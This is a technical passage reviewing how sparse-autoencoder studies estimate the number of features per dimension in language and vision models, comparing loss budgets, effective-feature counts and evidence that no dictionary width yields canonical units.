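OpenAI has not published the activation dimension of GPT-4, so these counts cannot be converted into features per dimension. The conversion is possible for Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 4,096 coordinates per layer. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained dictionaries of four widths on its fifteenth layer at an average L0 of 32. With about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 latents, the variance explained was 0.653, 0.681, 0.703 and 0.720. A researcher who allows 35 per cent of the variance to go unexplained would pick the narrowest dictionary and report 4 latents per dimension. A tolerance of 32 per cent gives 8, 30 per cent gives 16, and 29 per cent gives 32, so lowering the tolerance by six percentage points multiplies the count by eight.

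The limit on L0 matters just as much on this layer. In the law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted, the variance explained at L0 = 32 cannot exceed 0.760, however wide the dictionary. Another SAE with only 32,000 latents reached 0.763, because it used about 100 latents per token. The fitted law therefore implies that no dictionary can meet a budget of 24 per cent unexplained variance at L0 = 32. At an L0 of about 100, meeting that budget takes at most 8 latents per dimension.

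The count also depends on the amount of training. The figures for the four widths come from runs on 1.28 billion tokens. With a tenth of that training, none of them reached 0.68, so a researcher who could train only that long would have concluded that 128,000 latents were too few for a target that 32,000 can meet. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a similar trade-off between training and number of latents. In one case, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error by less than 1 per cent and reduced L0 by 30 per cent. Anyone comparing two layers has to give both the same training, or enough that more would make no difference.

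Even with equal training, a higher count may not mean more features. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the relation between width and error separately for all 68 layers across two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs that Google had released. The exponent that corresponds to α varied widely with depth. It was lowest around the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, where it came within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value. At a common budget, some layers therefore need many more extra latents than others for the same improvement.

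Zaher and colleagues link this variation to the shape of the region that the activations occupy. In real layers, the region's number of dimensions and its curvature are strongly correlated, so they built 150 artificial surfaces in which the two varied independently. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast error fell with width. On surfaces of seven or more dimensions, it accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the rate, and curvature for 9 per cent. Curvature was the better predictor of the error left at the largest width, and the SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. These results agree with the covering argument, in which r sets the exponent. They also mean that a few features that trace out curved surfaces can give a layer a higher budgeted count than its neighbour, even if the layer doesn't represent more separate properties.

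### The error that extra latents do not remove

The constant B in the GPT-4 law surprised Gao and colleagues, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything, but including it improved the fit substantially. They suggest that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured resemble random noise. When they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, with 32 active latents, the exponent was about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small. Halving the error that width can remove takes about 14 times as many latents at an exponent of 0.26, and more than 30 million times as many at 0.04. The error from such a noise-like component would therefore look constant over the widths that are practical to train.

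If the leftover error is noise, a sensible budget should exclude it, and the constant marks where to stop. At L0 = 32 on GPT-4, ε would then have to stay above about 0.20. But Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error has structure. They fitted a linear map to predict each token's SAE error vector, x − x̂, from the original activation x. Across the SAEs they tested on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of these vectors, and typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 per cent explained. Large dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones.

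The average error can meet a loss budget while reconstruction remains poor in particular contexts at every width. A count at that budget gives little information about the features that matter in those contexts.

Engels and colleagues separate the linearly predictable part of the error from the remainder. At a fixed L0, in the two middle layers with the most SAEs to compare, the predictable part shrank as the dictionaries widened by more than an order of magnitude, while the remainder stayed roughly constant. They infer that features still missing from the dictionary lie mainly in the predictable part, and that the remainder is probably not a sum of unlearned directions. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one dictionary. The SAE for the remainder left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the SAE for the predictable part, and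 its latents scored about five points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small, so the remainder may still contain some ordinary features.

The remainder also affects the model's output. Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost predictive performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. A researcher who sets ε above the remainder therefore leaves out something the rest of the network responds to. If the remainder consists of curved or dense structures that no short list of directions can capture, the count correctly omits it but covers only part of what the layer represents. If it contains unlearned features, the count is too low. A tighter budget would not show which is the case, because at that L0 the count would rise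 without limit as ε approached the remainder.

Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel alongside the latents, for subspaces that are hard to code sparsely. Such a channel could let a smaller dictionary meet the same loss budget. Its size would need a stated limit, since a channel with all d dimensions could copy the activation and reduce the count to zero.

### Budgets in the network's own loss

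Squared error weights all directions in activation space equally, including those the network hardly uses. Many researchers prefer to limit how much the network's own loss rises when x̂ replaces x. The definition of N(ε, k) stays the same, with this rise as the measure of distortion instead of squared error.

Converting between a budget in squared error and a budget in loss is sometimes easy. Gao and colleagues found that when they varied only the width and kept L0 fixed, squared error and the rise in loss followed a smooth power law. The same conversion does not work for other kinds of SAE, because at equal squared error, their SAEs raised the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions did. It also does not work across layers. In the last two layers of GPT-2 small, squared error improved while the rise in loss continued to grow. A budget in squared error would therefore tend to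 give those layers lower counts than the layers before them, while a budget in loss would tend to give them higher counts.

The same dictionary can look nearly perfect or quite poor depending on the scale used for the loss. When Gao and colleagues inserted their 16-million-latent reconstruction into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, measured against setting the layer's activations to zero. But zeroing that layer is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to measure how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss, which was 10 per cent of what GPT-4 had used. The dictionary therefore meets a budget that allows at most 2 per cent of the loss to be missing but fails one that requires at least half of the training compute to be preserved, although both budgets sound reasonable.

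Researchers can also train an SAE directly on the loss that the budget limits. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three training targets on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The standard SAE minimised squared error. The end-to-end SAE instead minimised the change in the model's output probabilities. A third SAE minimised that change too, but was also trained to keep the activations of later layers close to their original values. All three started with 46,080 latents, and Braun and colleagues counted those that stayed alive, meaning active at least once in 500,000 tokens. The last column divides this count by the layer's 768 dimensions.

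| Training target | Rise in loss | L0 | Live latents | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.145 | 69 | 26,000 | 34 |
| Output probabilities | 0.144 | 28 | 22,000 | 29 |
| Output probabilities and later layers | 0.125 | 37 | 15,000 | 20 |

The third SAE did the least damage to the model and had the fewest live latents. Both end-to-end SAEs also activated about half as many latents per token as the standard one, or fewer, so comparing them at equal L0 would favour them even more. Much of what the standard SAE's latents represent seems to matter little for the model's predictions. The standard SAE's directions were also closer to their nearest neighbours, which suggests more feature splitting.

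These are still upper bounds, possibly loose ones, because Braun and colleagues did not search for the smallest dictionary that would suffice. They also report that a higher learning rate reduces the number of live latents in any of the three types of SAE, with little reduction in performance. More tuning might therefore change the gap between 34 and 20.

Another weakness of a budget on the output is that a network can meet it while computing its predictions differently from the original. Activations in later layers differed much more from the originals with the end-to-end SAE than with the standard one. The end-to-end SAE's latents may therefore rely on pathways that the model does not normally use, in which case counting them would not count the model's own features. The penalty on later layers largely removed this difference.

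*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains the SAE on squared error, then briefly fine-tunes it on squared error and output probabilities together. This takes less compute than full end-to-end training and gives slightly larger gains. Fine-tuning on output probabilities alone made the squared error worse. A dictionary that fails a loss budget before fine-tuning might meet it afterwards with the same number of latents.

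Neither kind of budget determines which information a reconstruction preserves. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) considers linear readouts, which are simple predictors fitted to the activations to recover some property of the input. He proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 while each preserves a readout that the other damages. He then trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, all with 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 32. One SAE in each pair had an extra loss term that rewarded preserving readouts. Across three pairs, this SAE distorted readouts 10.6 to 11.4 per cent less than the other, with practically the same squared error.

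The two SAEs in a pair would give the same count at a budget in squared error, but one could meet a budget on readouts that the other fails. The new SAE was clearly better on about two-thirds of randomly chosen readouts, but it was worse on some others and on a standard test of whether the model can work out which of two people a sentence refers to. A single number ε averages over such differences, so anyone setting a budget must also specify what the reconstruction has to preserve.

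### Who sets the budget

The obvious way to choose ε is by what the activations are used for, as Fel and colleagues did for DINOv3. In their rounding test, classification and segmentation tolerated losing about 20 per cent of the variance, but depth estimation tolerated losing only about 10 per cent.

The budget for depth is thus half the budget for classification. Halving the budget would multiply the count by 2.8 with one active latent and a three-dimensional region, or by about 14 with the exponent that Gao and colleagues found on GPT-2 small and no constant term. Neither figure is a measurement of DINOv3, but both suggest that the same layer could have several times as many features per dimension for someone studying depth as for someone studying object classes.

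Supporters of a budgeted count can accept this. Depth estimation draws on finer distinctions than classification, so a description adequate for depth should reasonably contain more parts. However, the ratio then depends on the task as well as the layer. DINOv3 is a general-purpose model, and its activations may serve untested tasks, some of which could need more than 90 per cent of the variance. For a language model, the rise in next-token loss is a more natural choice because pretraining minimised that loss, but someone still has to decide how large a rise is acceptable.

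A tolerance measured by rounding may also be too generous for an SAE. Rounding spreads small errors over all coordinates and inputs, while SAE errors concentrate on particular contexts. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wes Gurnee in which SAE errors raised a language model's loss more than random errors of the same size. Later work found that the difference disappeared when the comparison errors pointed from one real activation towards another, so the direction of an error matters as well as its size. A researcher would need to run the task on the dictionary's reconstructions before using 20 or 10 per cent as its budget.

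## The view that only an effective, comparative count is available

A feature count at a fixed loss budget can change several-fold when the budget changes slightly. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) replace the literal count with an effective one that weights each latent by how heavily the sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses it. They recommend using it to compare networks, not to state how many features a single network has.

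### From activation shares to effective features

The calculation starts from a trained SAE:

1. Run the SAE on many inputs and add up each latent's activations. Call the total for latent i Aᵢ.
2. Divide by the sum over all latents to get the latent's share, pᵢ = Aᵢ / (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_D).
3. Compute the entropy of the shares with natural logarithms, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
4. Take the exponential, F = e^H. This is the number of effective features.
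5. Divide F by d, the number of neurons in the layer.

"Neurons" here means the layer's coordinates, so the final ratio is a version of features per dimension. MDL-SAEs uses a different entropy, which is the sum of the bits needed for each latent's state on each input.

If ten latents have equal shares of the total activation, F is 10. Unequal shares give a lower number. If one latent accounts for half of the total activation and fifty others for 1 per cent each, F is about 14, although 51 latents are in use. Dead latents have no effect, and F lies between 1 and D.

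Ecologists use the same formula to compare the diversity of habitats. It belongs to a family called the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species. At one end of the range, every latent with a non-zero share counts fully, which gives 51 in the example. Another member, the participation ratio, uses squared shares and gives about 4. Bereska and colleagues defend the entropy version partly by its mathematical properties, such as continuity and the way it combines independent sets. Other Hill numbers share those two properties, so the choice rests mainly on the claim that F is the smallest number of neurons that can carry the features without interference.

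Weighting does address a real weakness of counting live latents. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, list several SAEs for the same layer of the language model Pythia-2.8B, each with 196,608 latents. As the sparsity penalty varied, the number of live latents ranged from about 84,000 to 188,000 (43 to 96 per cent), while the share of loss recovered stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. If many of the additional latents are rarely active, they would add little to F.

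The case for weighting latents by activation comes from the L1 penalty, the sum of activations that the SAE is trained to minimise along with the error. Each unit of activation adds the same amount to the penalty, so activating a latent is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset that amount. Bereska and colleagues also treat activation as proportional to the improvement, which is not quite right. If a latent's direction has length 1 and its activation z minimises the training objective, switching it off with the other latents unchanged raises the squared error by z² + λz, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Doubling z therefore multiplies the error the latent removes by between two and four. Shares of the error removed would usually be more unequal than shares of activation, so using them as weights would usually give a smaller F.

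### Validation on toy models

Bereska and colleagues trained 100 versions of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, each with 20 features and 5 neurons, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. Each feature was 30 per cent less important than the one before, so representing the last few did little to reduce the loss. The ratio of represented features to neurons could not exceed 4.

Bereska and colleagues took reference values from the toy models' weights, where the overlaps between feature directions are visible. When computed from the weights, both F and the Frobenius count matched these values almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. They then tried to recover the values from activations alone, which is harder. For each model, they collected 10,000 activation vectors, trained an SAE with 40 latents on them, and computed F from its activation shares. The result had a correlation of 0.94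 with the reference values. The Frobenius count failed this test, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the reference values ran from 1 to 4.

The correlation stayed high across most of the dictionary widths and penalties tested. It fell when the penalty was strong enough to suppress features and when very large dictionaries split them.

A correlation of 0.94 means that F rises and falls with the reference values. The correlation would be just as high if every value of F were doubled, so it supports using F to rank networks more than it supports any particular count. The 100 models covered nearly the whole range of sparsity, which makes them easier to rank than networks that differ only slightly.

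### The coastline problem

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot pointed out in 1967 that the measured length of a coast depends on the length of the ruler. A shorter ruler follows smaller inlets and gives a longer measurement, possibly without limit. Bereska and colleagues make the comparison because F could also keep growing as wider dictionaries reveal ever finer features.

They tested this on a task called multi-task sparse parity. Each input contains twelve binary digits in three groups of four, along with a signal that selects one group. The network has to report whether that group contains an odd or even number of 1s. This design limits how many meaningful features there can be. The network had 64 hidden neurons, and the SAEs had between 32 and 1,024 latents.

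F levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was 0.1 or more, but with a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing across all the widths tested. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a suitable penalty reveals the network's own structure, while a weak one lets the SAE split features arbitrarily.

The plateau is good evidence that F need not grow with D, but weaker evidence that the plateau's level is a property of the network. The experiment fixed the penalty rather than the error, so SAEs trained with penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 could differ in accuracy as well as in splitting. Someone who picks the penalty because it produces a plateau has also assumed that a plateau exists.

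The plateau is also surprising in theory. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* explains that an L1 penalty can reward splitting down to single datapoints. The parity task has 12,288 possible inputs, far more than the number of latents in the largest dictionary, so an ideal dictionary might have continued to split. The plateau may therefore partly reflect which solutions the training procedure can find. Bereska and colleagues also tied the encoder's weights to the decoder's, which restricts how selectively a latent can respond.

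Proponents of this view accept that absolute counts change with the width and type of the sparse autoencoder. They advise holding those settings fixed and comparing networks, arguing that differences between networks remain meaningful even if other settings would change every count.

### Two figures for Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues also measured F in Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers, using SAEs that other researchers had trained. Each SAE had 32,768 latents for 512 coordinates. In the MLP (the feed-forward component) of layer 1, they report 21,000 active latents but only 5,600 effective features. Activation followed a power law, with a few heavily used latents and many rarely used ones, which F gives little weight.

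Those counts correspond to 41 active latents and 10.9 effective features per neuron. But the caption of the accompanying figure puts the peak at 10,000 features in the same MLP, or 20 times the number of neurons, and the text repeats the factor of 20. That factor is consistent with 10,000 features across 512 neurons, which is 19.5 per neuron, but not with 5,600. The two counts might come from different samples or an earlier version of the analysis, but the paper does not reconcile them. Anyone quoting effective features per neuron for this layer should give both values, 11 and 20.

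F levelled off after about 20,000 samples, so more text would probably not change it much. Bereska and colleagues tested only on the parity task whether F also levels off as the dictionary grows. For Pythia-70M they used a single dictionary width.

### What splitting does to F

It follows from the formula that splitting a latent with share s into n equal parts raises the entropy by s ln n and so multiplies F by n^s. The table starts from ten latents with equal shares.

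| Change | Latents in use | F |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One latent splits into equal halves | 11 | 10.7 |
| One latent splits 90 to 10 | 11 | 10.3 |
| All ten split into equal halves | 20 | 20 |
| An eleventh latent takes 90 per cent of all activation | 11 | 1.7 |

A single split adds less than one to F, and an uneven split adds even less. When every latent splits evenly, F doubles, just as the plain count does. Weighting therefore keeps many tiny fragments from raising F much, but it does not correct for a dictionary that divides everything evenly. The hundred or more latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found lie between these cases. If a single latent for "the" had 5 per cent of the activation and split into a hundred equal parts, F would rise by about 26 per cent.

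The amount of splitting depends on the type of SAE. In dictionaries for Pythia-160M with about 32 active latents per input, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports 247 duplicated latents (about 8 per cent of the dictionary) for a ReLU SAE and 15 for an SAE that keeps only the k largest latents. If each duplicate shared the work of an average latent equally, the 247 would raise F by about 6 per cent.

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that splitting inflates F. They suggest that latents that always occur together are probably pieces of one feature, and they tried to find such groups from the eigenvalues of a co-occurrence matrix. The rank of that matrix cannot exceed the number of neurons, so the method could never detect superposition. Co-occurrence would also miss splits like the base64 one, because its letter and digit latents respond to different tokens.

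The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. The network has gained a feature and lost none, yet F falls from 10 to 1.7. Bereska and colleagues state that adding a feature always raises the count, but this is false when the new feature dominates.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single dominant direction held 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Their SAEs, which kept the k largest latents, typically combined dozens of latents to rebuild this direction, and almost none of these recurred when training began from a different random seed. When they added an L1 penalty on GPT-2, the most important latents became much more reproducible. But the number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307, while L0 and the error outside that direction changed by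 less than 1 per cent. Delisle and Tan did not compute F, but it could differ considerably between SAEs with almost the same sparsity and error, because latents that rebuild a very large direction can take up much of the total activation.

### Whether F is a number of neurons

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, which would make F/d = 1 the exact point at which superposition begins. They derive this from Shannon's source coding theorem, but the theorem concerns bits. The entropy of the shares is the average number of bits needed to report which latent a randomly chosen unit of activation came from, or about 12.5 bits for 5,600 equally likely latents. Taking the exponential of that entropy gives 5,600 again, which is a number of equally likely symbols, not neurons.

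The number of neurons a code needs also depends on which features are active together, which F does not measure. Ten latents of equal strength give F = 10 whether they are always active together or active one at a time, equally often. If they are always active together, every activation vector lies along one line, so one neuron is enough. A good SAE would merge those ten latents, but F does not show that they should be merged.

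F can be too high even when the features are separate. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If exactly one feature is active at a time, the other two readouts are negative, a ReLU sets them to zero, and the decoder recovers the active feature exactly. If the three features are used equally, F is 3, but two neurons are enough to carry them.

F can also be too low. Bereska and colleagues imagine a network with 1,000 interpretable features, most of them rarely active, and an F of 50. If those features can occur in any combination and the network must read each one exactly with a linear map, it needs 1,000 neurons, because rare features require independent directions just as common ones do.

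If the readout may be slightly wrong, far fewer neurons can be enough. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider m features of which at most k are active at once. They prove that about k² log m neurons are enough for linear readouts with a small fixed error, and that the number cannot be much lower. With nonlinear decoding, classical results in compressed sensing allow exact recovery from about k log(m/k). For 10,000 features with ten active at once, these expressions give about 920 and 70, leaving out constant factors that can be large. F would be 10,000 if the features had equal shares, but neither expression contains the shares.

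The best evidence for the claim comes from small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Some were trained normally, and others were made with Tracr, a tool that compiles readable programs into network weights. Bereska and colleagues found about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. As they compressed the reversal network from 45 dimensions, the effective feature count F stayed roughly constant until it equalled the number of dimensions d. Further compression reduced F in step with d, and accuracy then collapsed. They suggest that F may be meaningful as an absolute count in such constrained settings.

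The striking agreement comes from tasks that probably keep most features active on most inputs, as Bereska and colleagues note. Such features cannot easily share dimensions, so the number in use should roughly equal the number of neurons needed. The claim has not been tested where F exceeds d, which is where a measure of superposition has to work. Elsewhere, Bereska and colleagues call F an effective alphabet size, and the mathematics supports that description better.

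### Comparisons under the same settings

F could still be useful for comparing networks if SAEs with the same settings distorted each network in the same way. Bereska and colleagues' comparisons depend on this condition. They found that training the parity networks with more dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, steadily lowered F, by up to half. They also used F to compare networks before and after adversarial training.

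The same L1 penalty coefficient can affect two layers differently if their activations differ in scale. If one layer's activations are c times as large as another's, its squared error is c² times as large but its penalty is only c times as large. A coefficient of λ on the larger activations then works like a coefficient of λ/c on the smaller ones. A tenfold difference in scale therefore has the same effect as lowering the coefficient from 0.1, where F levelled off in the parity test, to 0.01, where F kept growing. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling activations to a common size before they train the SAEs.

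An older pair of dictionary sets for Pythia-70M shows how much the settings can matter. Marks and Mueller (2023), in *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, trained both sets on the outputs of the model's six MLPs. Within each set, every layer had the same width and penalty, but the wider set had three times the penalty of the narrower one. The counts of live latents below come from their published percentages.

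| Layer | Live latents, D = 8,192 | L0 | Live latents, D = 32,768 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,200 | 10 | 5,700 | 3 |
| 1 | 7,300 | 45 | 5,200 | 11 |
| 2 | 4,800 | 62 | 3,900 | 16 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 175 | 7,400 | 40 |
| 4 | 6,600 | 174 | 6,200 | 29 |
| 5 | 5,500 | 235 | 4,300 | 44 |

Layer 0 has about 70 per cent more live latents than layer 3 in the narrower set, but 23 per cent fewer in the wider set. A researcher who held the settings fixed would therefore have ranked the layers differently depending on the settings chosen. This is partly because layer 0 used nearly every latent in the narrower dictionary and had no room for more. Marks and Mueller also thought the wider set's penalty was too strong, and they soon released better dictionaries.

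These are counts of live latents, not effective features, and F might have varied less. But the table shows that SAEs trained with identical settings differ in sparsity. They also differ in accuracy, with the loss recovered in the wider set ranging from 72 to 95 per cent. The same problem could affect Bereska and colleagues' comparison of layers in Pythia-70M, where F rises early, falls in the middle layers and rises again. Repeating the comparison at several widths and penalties, and reporting L0 and distortion alongside F, would show whether the ranking of layers holds.

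Bereska and colleagues list further limits. Latents that play no part in the network's computation inflate F, and poor reconstruction can lower it. The entropy treats latents as independent contributors, although real features can be correlated or switch one another on and off. F also depends on the inputs, which should match the data the network normally processes. They conclude that F is a proxy for the complexity of a representation, because a wider SAE can always split broad features into more specific ones, and nobody can be sure whether it discovered or created them.

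Peng and colleagues give a reason not to abandon the literal count yet. They consider activations that are exact combinations of at most K features from a list of M. They prove that if the combinations are varied enough, any dictionary with M − 1 entries that still describes every input exactly must use twice as many active entries for some input. A sudden jump in the number of active latents needed would then reveal a true count. However, the theorem assumes exact reconstruction and concerns the worst input, whereas SAEs leave some error and L0 is an average, so an ordinary comparison of SAEs could miss the jump even if it exists.

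## The view that no dictionary size is the right one

Counts based on description length, loss budgets and effective features all come from some dictionary. A more sceptical view is that any count based on width describes the dictionary, not the network, because each width divides the same activations into different units and no width gives the correct units. The main evidence comes from Leask and colleagues, who compared SAEs of many widths on the same layer.

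"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A complete set includes every feature, and an atomic one contains no unit that divides into smaller ones. An incomplete set gives too low a count, composite units can give too high a count, and without uniqueness two careful researchers could get different counts from the same layer.

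### Moving latents between dictionaries

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its active latents, so a researcher can copy a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure how the error changes. Leask and colleagues call the latent novel if the error falls, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. They call it a reconstruction latent if the error rises, because the smaller SAE already had that information and the stitched version now adds it twice.

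They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Trying every combination of latents would have taken too much compute, so they sorted latents by the cosine similarity between each one's direction and the closest direction in the smaller SAE. Adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, and adding the others tended to increase it. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below this cut-off, and adding them to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10 per cent. One of these latents responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest SAE's error was 22 per cent higher than on other inputs, compared with 13 per cent higher for the SAE that had the latent.

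Chance differences between training runs explain only a small part of this. Between SAEs of the same width, 94 per cent of latents had a close match, so about 6 per cent would look novel, compared with 43 per cent here.

The other latents in the larger SAE resembled one or more latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues replaced these in groups, which nearly always lowered L0. According to the main text, the replacements reduced the error on average, but according to an appendix, they generally increased it. Leask and colleagues conclude that these latents largely encode the same information more sparsely. A count based on width treats them as new features, just like the novel latents.

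Shi and colleagues point out that similarity varies continuously, so the cut-off doesn't mark a natural boundary. On Gemma 2 2B, the cut-off that worked was 0.4. The number of novel latents therefore depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses, but the lower error shows that the smaller dictionary was missing something.

### Breaking latents into parts

Wide dictionaries could still combine separate properties into single latents. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours the dictionary with nine latents, although the network represents six properties.

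To look for such composites, they trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 latents and learned to reconstruct the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, using about four latents for each and explaining 55 per cent of the variance. The reconstruction of the Albert Einstein direction, for instance, used meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

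A latent can be identified fairly well from its meta-latents. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, descriptions of the meta-latents that make up one latent's direction and asked it to pick that latent from five. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20 per cent. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. In a layer with 768 dimensions, 49,152 latents come to 64 per dimension, and 2,304 meta-latents come to 3. If the meta-latents are the real units, the larger figure is mostly a count of their combinations.

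The decomposition, though, leaves nearly half the variance of the directions unexplained, and that remainder may hold whatever is specific to Einstein. Shi and colleagues add that reconstructing decoder weights with the meta-SAE doesn't test activations or interventions. Nobody has shown that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

These results count against the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues that a large enough dictionary returns the network's true features. Narrow dictionaries left information out, and a wide one contained composites. But the evidence covers only two language models and no very large SAEs. None of the tested widths has been found to give a set that is both complete and atomic, though this doesn't rule out a criterion that could select a width. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They acknowledge that their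 methods cannot identify the best width for a task, and recommend trying several. When they used single latents to predict known properties of text in eight datasets, the effect of width on accuracy varied by dataset.

### Why an optimal dictionary splits hierarchies

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* explains why dictionary learning with a penalty on total activation cannot settle on one latent for "dog" and another for "labrador", even if the layer stores them as separate features. Feature splitting may therefore not be the evidence about the network that it appears to be.

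Suppose the layer represents "dog" by a direction u and "labrador" by a perpendicular direction v, both of length 1. On a labrador, the activation vector is u + v. Latents that match u and v would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing along u + v rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a labrador latent that includes the dog direction, which leaves the dog latent active only on other dogs. No latent in the dictionary is then active for all dogs, even though the layer has a single direction for "dog".

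The general argument asks whether a small change to the latents' activations could lower the loss. For each latent j that is sometimes off, define

sⱼ = zⱼ / (average of zⱼ) − 1,

where zⱼ is its activation. This equals −1 whenever the latent is off. If θ is the angle between the directions of latents i and j, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

min sⱼ ≤ −cos θ ≤ max sⱼ,

with the minimum and maximum taken over the inputs on which latent i is off. For two independent yes/no features that are each active less than half the time, sⱼ runs from −1 to above 1, so any angle is allowed. But if "labrador" is never active without "dog", its s is always −1 while "dog" is off. Then cos θ has to be 1, which means that the two latents point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain two distinct latents of which one is active only when the other is, however the network arranges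 its directions.

An SAE trained on GPT-2 small fits this prediction. On text like its training data, none of about 14 million pairs of sufficiently active latents broke the condition. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or code, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loan words in English was active so widely on French Wikipedia that a latent for "as" or "like" was never active without it.

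Splitting is therefore no evidence that a network lacks broad features or stores only narrow ones, because the training objective would produce it either way. The objective can also produce extra latents when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a better combination of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty strengths. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a single yes/no property spread over at least ten latents. Most of these responded to separate small groups of prompts, and the groupings had no evident meaning.

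The optimality conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they assume an encoder that always finds the best code. They also depend on the penalty. An SAE that keeps only the k largest latents has no penalty on total activation, so if k is large enough, there is less pressure to merge "dog" into "labrador".

### A test for latents that do not split

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of that kind to test whether some latents survive every increase in width. They call the features on their theory's fixed list atoms. Besides their theorem about exact dictionaries, they prove what they call the recovery principle: even a dictionary that is too small will approximately recover the most common atoms, provided it may use the right number of latents per input and the atoms vary enough relative to one another. A dictionary of width D recovers atom i if

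pᵢ ≥ C · T(D),

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, T(D) is the sum of these shares over all atoms beyond the D most common, and C is a constant. As D grows, T(D) shrinks, so rarer atoms join the dictionary and the common ones stay. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number certain to be recovered grows only as the square root of D, although many more were recovered in simulations.

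The theory also covers hierarchies of features. A wide enough dictionary should have one latent that is active whenever the parent feature is, and another for each child.

A latent that represents an atom should thus have a match in every larger dictionary, while a composite should eventually break up. Peng and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector, with 3,072 and 4,096 coordinates respectively. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The table gives the number of latents with a match in every larger dictionary. The figures per dimension divide that count by the number of coordinates in the model's vectors.

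| Dictionary width | Gemini: persistent latents | Per dimension | Nemotron: persistent latents | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59%) | 0.1 | 259 (51%) | 0.06 |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (73%) | 1.0 | 2,841 (69%) | 0.7 |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48%) | 5.2 | 12,750 (39%) | 3.1 |

Changing the width is not the main cause of the lower percentages at 32,768, which seem to count against the theory. When the researchers retrained the Gemini dictionary at the same width from a different random seed, only 54 per cent of its directions had a match, and the two larger dictionaries preserved almost as many. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, whereas directions from principal component analysis matched at most 15 per cent of the time.

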